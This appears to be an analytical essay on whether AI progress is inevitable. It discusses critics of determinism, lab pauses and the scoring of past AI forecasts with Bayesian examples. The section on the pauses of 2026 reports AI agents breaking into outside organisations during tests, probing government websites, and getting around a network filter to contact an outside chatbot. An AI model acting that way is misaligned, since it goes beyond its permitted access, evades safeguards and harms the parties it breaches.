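The strongest criticism of inevitability builds on MacKenzie's point. If belief helps to keep a trend going, then people who call the trend inevitable are helping to produce it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, makes this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It argues that companies use the promise of AGI to raise the money their approach depends on. Governments that accept the promise hold back from regulating today's products, and the United States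 under both Biden and Trump has gone further by actively helping its companies to race. The institute says that talk of AGI gives this process a "veneer of inevitability", because it seems that if one company does not build AGI, another will.

On this view, the investment boom is not independent evidence that progress will continue, because the forecast helped to cause the boom. The institute cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Amid fears of Japanese dominance, the programme made similar promises about general advances in AI and relied in a similar way on more computing power and data. The institute says that it is now universally regarded as a failure. Dotson (2015) applies a related concern about democracy to Silicon Valley's slogan of "permissionless innovation". Citizens who believe that a technology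 is unavoidable have no reason to ask for a say in it.

A defender of the pipeline argument can accept much of this. A boom that rests partly on belief still funds chips, and the models trained on those chips still improve. The institute's evidence is also mostly about AGI. It cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. Someone can agree with them and still expect a better model next spring. But the criticism weakens a forecast that runs for many years, because confidence can collapse before any technical limit is reached.

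"If we don't, someone else will" is also a checkable factual claim. It was plausible for a cheap, published method like DeepSeek's for training models to reason, but it is much less plausible for a training run that costs billions and needs chips few companies can obtain. If the three or four leading companies stopped together, the next in line might take years to replace them.

Morrison (2025), a novelist, argues from history that people have often abandoned or held back a technology. A fleet of battery-powered taxis ran in London in 1897 and was scrapped within two years. Reproductive cloning seemed close after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but in 2005 the United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning, with 84 states in favour. Morrison also lists thalidomide, asbestos and leaded petrol, and notes that NASA no longer has the tools and skills to rebuild the engines of its Moon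 rocket.

These cases show that some technologies do stop, but they are less help in judging which ones will. Morrison collects only technologies that people gave up, so his list has the opposite fault to Skarupke's list of methods that made it into released models. In several cases, people gave up one use of a technology but kept the technology itself. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for a bone marrow cancer, and breeders clone livestock. Electric taxis returned to London in 2019, when batteries had become good enough, much as Heilbroner would have expected.

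Dafoe's mechanism helps to sort the remaining cases. A country that banned leaded petrol could switch to another fuel without losing anything to its rivals, and even so the worldwide phase-out was not complete until 2021. A country that forbids human cloning loses no military strength or export industry. Companies and governments that compete over AI believe that falling behind would harm them greatly, so they will find it harder to stop, even if that belief is wrong.

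Morrison wrote in August 2025 that hopes for reasoning in language models had failed, and that the systems with gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad were specialised machines that changed nothing. His judgement has held up poorly. About a year later, the public could use a model that solved nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. This doesn't make AGI inevitable, but it shows the risk of predicting the end of a technology from one summer's disappointments.

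### Determinism among the critics

Critics of a technology can be as deterministic as its enthusiasts. The technology researcher danah boyd defines determinism as the belief that if we do x, then y is inevitable. She points out in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024) that "social media will destroy democracy" is just as deterministic as the old promise that social media would connect the world. She thinks critics avoid being called determinists mainly because their opponents call them other things, such as enemies of progress.

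She proposes thinking in probabilities instead. Some futures are more likely than others, and a new technology changes the odds, so it isn't enough to say that anything could happen. A good doctor estimates what a treatment will probably do for a particular patient, then watches what it does. Politicians often come closer to this way of thinking than the debate over determinism suggests. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* uses the example of a video lecture that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 under the title "AI could wipe out the working class". Whether that title is deterministic depends on whether he means the "could".

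boyd's definition also applies to a favourite argument of sceptics, that every exponential curve must flatten. Without a date the statement is true and harmless. It becomes deterministic when somebody concludes that a particular curve will flatten soon, whatever anyone does about it. That inference leaves out the same people as the enthusiast's version does. Curves bend when investors withdraw, customers lose interest, governments intervene or engineers fail to find the next method, and each of these is something that might or might not happen.

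After criticizing determinism for an entire article, Tuomi slipped into it himself. He predicted that the self-feeding growth of the chip and software industries was "about to end" because they had become too large a part of the economy. Exponential growth, he wrote, usually ends when it starts to matter. He was partly right. About two years later, Intel and AMD hit a thermal limit and could no longer make a single processor core faster at the old pace. But companies kept putting more transistors on a chip for many years, and the industry grew far larger than it was in 2002. Tuomi could not have worked out from a general rule about exponential growth whether core speed or transistor count would slow.

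Some confidence in a fixed future may be useful to the people building it. boyd borrows the word "projectory" from Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied NASA. Scientists planning a space mission project their present work into the future as if it were certain to happen, which helps a team hold together through years of unstable funding. The chip industry's roadmap had a similar use. So did the trend charts that the US Air Force made in the early 1950s, which plotted past progress to help it decide which aircraft to fund (The Technium, *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*). An outsider who later cites such a plan as evidence of where the technology is heading is treating an intention as an observation. boyd thinks that budgets and politicians keep NASA's plans from doing much harm, and that the AI companies had fewer restraints when she wrote.

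### Is the pipeline argument deterministic?

The pipeline argument relies on some of the claims above and has no need of others.

| Claim | Does the pipeline argument need it? |
|---|---|
| Inventions come in a fixed order (Heilbroner) | No. Skarupke expects progress from many directions and does not care which |
| Only one future is possible (Bimber's strict sense) | No, unless its conclusion is that nothing could stop progress |
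| People let efficiency decide (Bimber's second sense) | Partly. It assumes that laboratories will go on wanting what benchmarks measure |
| Technology has unintended effects (Bimber's third sense) | No. This is about consequences |
| Competition forces adoption (Dafoe) | Yes, for the premise that good results usually reach products |
| Large systems gain momentum (Hughes) | It helps for the next few years |

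The argument therefore relies on a mild technological determinism, in which competition drives progress through people's decisions. Laboratories release good models because they would otherwise lose customers, and they pay for new research because their rivals do. If competition weakened, a defender of the argument would have to lower the forecast.

Some versions do assume inevitability. Cowen comes close when he appeals to the logic of AI, as does anyone who assumes that a method will come into use because it exists. Other versions are conditional forecasts. For example, "Models will keep improving if investment grows and companies go on releasing them" does not imply that investment must grow.

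Leaving out the conditions of a forecast doesn't prove determinism, though critics often treat it as proof. Most people who make the argument leave the conditions out, just as someone who says the train arrives at nine leaves out strikes and snow without believing that trains are beyond human control. A better test is whether the forecaster would revise the forecast if a condition failed. Carlini and Raffel would both revise their expectations if the money ran out, so neither is a determinist by this test. A forecaster who answers that somebody else would build it anyway has made a further claim, and has to show who that would be and how they would pay for it.

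A forecast can pass this test and still mislead people. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that models will improve at the present rate for three years if investment, law and release policies stay favourable, and 30% confident otherwise. If the chance that they all stay favourable is 70%, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

A reader who hears "90%" without the condition overestimates the probability by 18 points. Omitting the condition matters most when someone can control whether it holds. A minister who hears that progress will continue may not realise that the forecaster assumed the minister would do nothing. A forecaster can leave the conditions unstated without much harm when predicting the next release, because its model already exists, but a forecast of five years of progress at the present rate depends mostly on its conditions.

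### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading laboratories stopped some of their own work. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its September post *Path to Astra* says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, suspended its riskier reinforcement learning settings.

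OpenAI went further in September. During a training run on the 20th, an agent got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in new safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

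Executives stopped large, expensive projects even though no law required it and no technical limit was involved. Anyone who holds that nothing can stop this technology has to explain these decisions.

But the pauses were too short and too narrow to show up in any measure of progress. If OpenAI had stopped improving its models for two weeks, its score on Epoch's index would have been about half a point lower, given the usual gain of 14 points a year. On METR's trend, its best model's time horizon would have been about 7% shorter on any later date. That difference is much smaller than METR's interval for the last horizon it measured, which spans more than a factor of six. OpenAI actually stopped only part of its work, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting the big run.

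The limited data from the following months show no slowdown. Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October, and METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic covers a year that includes the August pause. OpenAI's researchers used coding agents much more in October than in September. The September pause applied only to the most capable models, so researchers could have been using others, but the company had plainly not stopped using AI for research.

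A pause delays every later model by the length of the pause, while a slower pace adds to the delay every month. With a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would grow 2.7-fold, and a laboratory that kept its old pace would have to stop work for half of that year to make the same progress. The laboratories have shown that they can pause for a few weeks, which is weak evidence that they could keep to a slower pace for years.

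On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators can observe how fast a company is moving, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, but their presence does not slow it down. The other two steps could slow companies down, but both depend on rivals taking part.

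Competition had already changed Anthropic's safety policy, which used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy is an explicit example of Dafoe's mechanism. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's broad pause.

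Others declined to join. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Competition does not always push companies to move faster. Customers and governments can punish a company whose agents break into other people's computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work without waiting for their rivals. If Dafoe is right, a company will stop alone when an accident does it more harm than the delay, but will slow down for years only if its rivals do too or a government requires it. The events of 2026 fit that pattern so far. If a single leading laboratory deliberately fell behind for a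 year and kept its customers, that would be strong evidence against Dafoe's view.

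## How past forecasts scored and how to weigh the evidence

The target dates of many forecasts about language models have now passed. Forecasts are easiest to score when they specify a quantity, a level and a date. "Progress will slow" specifies none of these, so whoever predicted it can nearly always find some sense in which it came true.

### The wall of November 2024

Within about a week in November 2024, three news organisations reported that leading laboratories were gaining less from larger models. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the reports. The Information wrote that OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Bloomberg reported that the next Gemini was falling short of Google's hopes and that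 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

These reports have held up in what they said about particular models. Bloomberg's article, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, correctly said that OpenAI was unlikely to release Orion, later named GPT-4.5, before early 2025. It also said that Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor in tests, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Anthropic still had not released that model by March 2025, as Carlini noted.

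The forecasts people drew from such reports did much worse. In December 2024, Breunig wrote in *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* that further gains would be "slow, incremental, and hard-fought". He argued that developers had inherited decades of internet text and decades of chip design paid for by video gamers, and had used up both in a few years. He gave no number or date, so we can't score his forecast strictly. But progress over the next 16 months is hard to call slow, since the longest time horizon METR had measured went from half an hour at most to about 17 hours.

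Bloomberg and Breunig both mentioned o1, the model that showed where the next gains would come from. Bloomberg gave it a short paragraph near the end, and Breunig read the industry's shift to agents as a sign that general progress had stalled. Their evidence was about one method, pretraining at larger and larger scale, and the forecast failed because laboratories had another method ready. Platformer warned at the time that the reports seemed accurate but were easy to misread.

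Claims from the same weeks about where progress would end are still unresolved. In *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, Gary Marcus called it a fantasy that scaling would turn language models into AGI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. Marcus set no date, and there is a year left in Amodei's range.

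### The bear case of March 2025

In *A Bear Case*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. It is too early to score that prediction, but some of his narrower claims can be scored now.

| Forecast | Outcome | How clearly it scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | METR put GPT-5's time horizon at over two hours, against 4 minutes for GPT-4 | Wrong about the product, untested for the model he had in mind |
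| Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though it may take years | Best score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 | Too optimistic, but hedged both ways |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond fields with easily checked answers | In late 2026 METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful | Holding up, though he set no threshold |

Ruthenis meant a GPT-5 trained with about a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, and he suspected that OpenAI would use the name for something else. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. Ruthenis may therefore still be right about pure scaling. His expectation that users would see only "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps"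 has held up badly. In *November Inflection* (2026), Fowler describes writing the last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. One programmer's account proves little about programmers in general, but it concerns daily work, where Ruthenis expected the least change.

Ruthenis also wrote that if models solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to produce a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Mathematicians had not finished checking the proof when the paper was written. Ruthenis did not say what would count as solving mathematics, so it is unclear whether this result comes close.

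Carlini proposed a remedy for this a week later. He asked anyone who believed in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a specific threshold that would change their mind if models crossed it. He also gave a test for the optimists, saying he would doubt a future of rapid growth if a year or two passed without anyone showing how to train the next models on the outputs of current ones.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

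*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a month after the bear case, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. The story's many numbers make it unusually easy to score.

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace it predicted. For example, the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, so on that measure, two months of predicted progress took about six months. In February 2026 the project put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress lagged the forecast most on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, where the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted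 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion.

The grade depends considerably on the averaging method. The mean or median of the categories gives 58 to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The latter figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The time horizon alone scores 104% against the trajectory the forecasters' model implied, but 66% against the one they drew on their chart by mistake. Self-grading can be biased, but the forecasters published each prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate the grade.

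Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the grade to between 70 and 90% in August. Part of the rise may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the list, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. Their largest error was about public concern, which had not risen on the survey they chose. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but had seen no sign of it.

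In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right about Anthropic, AI's speed-up of research was running five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected that 2027 would bring an AI system that a company would choose over its entire human research staff, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below half. Cotra observed that naively extrapolating the speed-up, if it compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Readers will be able to score these claims fairly clearly by the end of 2027.

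The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and seven months later the group expected automated research in 2027. Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but a date that moves this far in a year needs a wide uncertainty interval.

### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

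A larger group of 421 people predicted benchmark scores well. Most were fairly junior and expected rapid progress. Around the end of 2024, they forecast results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
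| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were probably more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of that error, but their revenue forecast would still have been too low with a corrected one.

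People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate at predicting benchmark results a year ahead. That accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whose longer-term forecasts to believe.

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. One can score these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose:

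(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better. Three questions are too few to judge anybody, but the contrast with the benchmarks is large. These questions also depended on what OpenAI would choose to declare.

Long-range forecasts are harder to assess. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel, whose median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median for a group with strong forecasting records was 2047. Nobody can score those dates for decades, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the dates for general AI moved later even while models improved. In July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for a weak version and October 2032 for a strong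 one. The move to later dates shows that forecasters changed their opinions, but neither question has an outcome yet.

### What the errors were about

Breunig and Ruthenis mostly underestimated capability. Enthusiasts more often got the timing wrong, or misjudged how the public and governments would react. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that METR's time horizon would reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and the first model above eight hours came out the following February, half a year after the predicted date. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was too cautious instead. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

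Forecasters also go wrong by misjudging a single input. In 2020 Cotra used the amount of compute AI might need to estimate when it would transform the economy. Scott Alexander's review of that forecast, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, says she came close on spending and the price of compute but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to about a 5-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 729-fold improvement. Cotra's 30% figure came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

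A tally of hits is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each forecast seemed beforehand. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent for bold predictions but poor for safe ones.

### A procedure for judging a trajectory

The following steps guard against most of these errors.

1. Name the quantity, the level and the date. Use a measure that will still work on that date, which at present rules out METR's original task set.
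2. Start from the trend and its measured error. Take the error from how far earlier forecasts missed over the same distance. Put a date on every reported limit as well. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a failure is evidence about one model on one day, while later models usually keep an ability that an earlier one had.
3. Sort the pipeline by stage and apply survival rates, which are lowest for published methods and highest for finished models. Then compare the result with earlier years. The trend already includes the effect of an ordinary pipeline, so only an unusually full or empty one should change the forecast.
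4. Check the inputs, especially any single number that drives the answer, as algorithmic progress did for Cotra.
5. List the decisions that could change the course, and who would make them. Budgets, release policies and laws belong here.
6. State the conditions next to the forecast, and write down what would change your mind. The authors of AI 2027 realised only in August 2026 that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for a government slowdown. They now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

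### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether the best public model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by at least 12 points during 2027. The recent trend is 14 points a year. Every other number in this example is invented.

If the errors in one-year forecasts from this trend have had a standard deviation of 4 points, a rise of 12 points is half a standard deviation below the central forecast. That makes the chance of a rise at least that large 69%, or odds of 2.24 to 1.

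The pipeline at the start of the year looks like this:

| Stage | Items | Chance that each reaches a public model in 2027 | Gain from each, in points | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, tested only in small models | 40 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tested at scale | 3 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Finished internal model | 1 | 85% | 5 | 4.25 |

The expected gains add up to 5.6 points, less than half of what the forecast needs. The rest has to come from work that nobody has finished yet. If the pipeline was about as full at the start of earlier years, when models went on to gain 14 points, then the current pipeline is typical and the odds stay at 2.24.

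New evidence then changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the forecast is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

A laboratory now announces that its internal model is its biggest advance so far. Suppose there is a 90% chance it would say this in a year when the forecast comes true and a 75% chance in a year when it fails. The ratio of these chances is 1.2, which raises the odds to 2.7 and the probability from 69% to 73%. If the laboratory is equally likely to make the announcement either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 69%.

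Silence from the same laboratory would be stronger evidence than an announcement. The probability of silence is 10% if the forecast is true and 25% if it is false, a ratio of 0.4, which lowers the forecast's probability to 47%. This reasoning applies only to a laboratory that normally announces its successes.

Suppose an outside evaluator tests the internal model and finds it at least 5 points ahead of the best public one. The company cannot produce that score at will, so the result is much less likely in a bad year than in a good one, say 20% against 60%. That ratio of 3 raises the original odds to 6.7 to 1, or 87%. The announcement's ratio of 1.2 no longer applies, because the measurement replaces the company's word about the same model. If the evaluator instead found a smaller lead, the ratio would be 0.4/0.8, and the probability would drop to 53%.

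METR's assessment of Anthropic is closer to this kind of evidence than to an announcement, although the company's redactions weaken it for outside readers. Mowshowitz objects that people should not have needed METR, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. He is right about anyone who already believed them, since a reader who starts at 95% moves only to 98% after the same measurement. But it moves a sceptic from 30% to 56%, and the sceptic has good reason to wait for it, because companies raising money might have said the same things anyway.

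The 87% assumes that training budgets keep growing and that nobody imposes a long slowdown. Suppose the first has a probability of 85% and the second 90%, independently, so that both hold with a probability of 76.5%. If either fails, suppose the forecast still has a 40% chance:

0.765 × 0.87 + 0.235 × 0.40 ≈ 0.76

The forecaster should report both figures, 87% under the stated conditions and 76% overall. A reader who thinks a slowdown is more likely can then change that probability and keep the rest of the forecast.

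### What to watch in 2027

Three hypotheses cover most of what could happen next. The trend may continue, it may slow because the methods become less effective, or people may slow it because of its cost or by choice.

| Observation in 2027 | Trend continues | Technical bend | Slowed by cost or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best public score on Epoch's index | About 14 points or more | Much less | Much less |
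| Internal models, scored by outsiders | A few months ahead of public ones | Flatten along with public ones | Pull further ahead, unless training itself has stopped |
| Training compute | Keeps growing | Keeps growing while scores flatten | Levels off before scores do |
| Gain from a tenfold rise in effective compute | As before | Shrinks | As before |
| Finished models that companies shelve | Few | Some, because they are hardly better | Many, because of price, safety or law |
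| Progress once a pause ends or money returns | No test | Stays slow | Returns to the old pace |
| The next flagship beats the last | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model reaches the top score on some benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory says its internal model is its best yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One prominent model disappoints | Likely | Likely | Likely |

None of the events in the last four rows would settle the question, although they will probably make most of the headlines. Even if progress slowed, models would still improve and scores on old benchmarks would still approach the maximum. A disappointing model would not show that progress is ending either, since Orion disappointed its makers shortly before a period of rapid progress. High spending on data centres early in the year would also be weak evidence, because companies placed many of those orders long before.

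Public scores alone can show a slowdown but not its cause. Determining whether the cause is technical or a shortage of money requires figures on training compute and outside tests of internal models. The order of events also matters, since disappointing results can lead investors to cut funding. If scores flatten before budgets fall, the cause was probably technical.

One year of data can reveal only a large change. With the invented error of 4 points, a rise of 7 points in 2027 would favour a halved pace over the old one by about 4.6 to 1, while a rise of 11 points would barely favour either.
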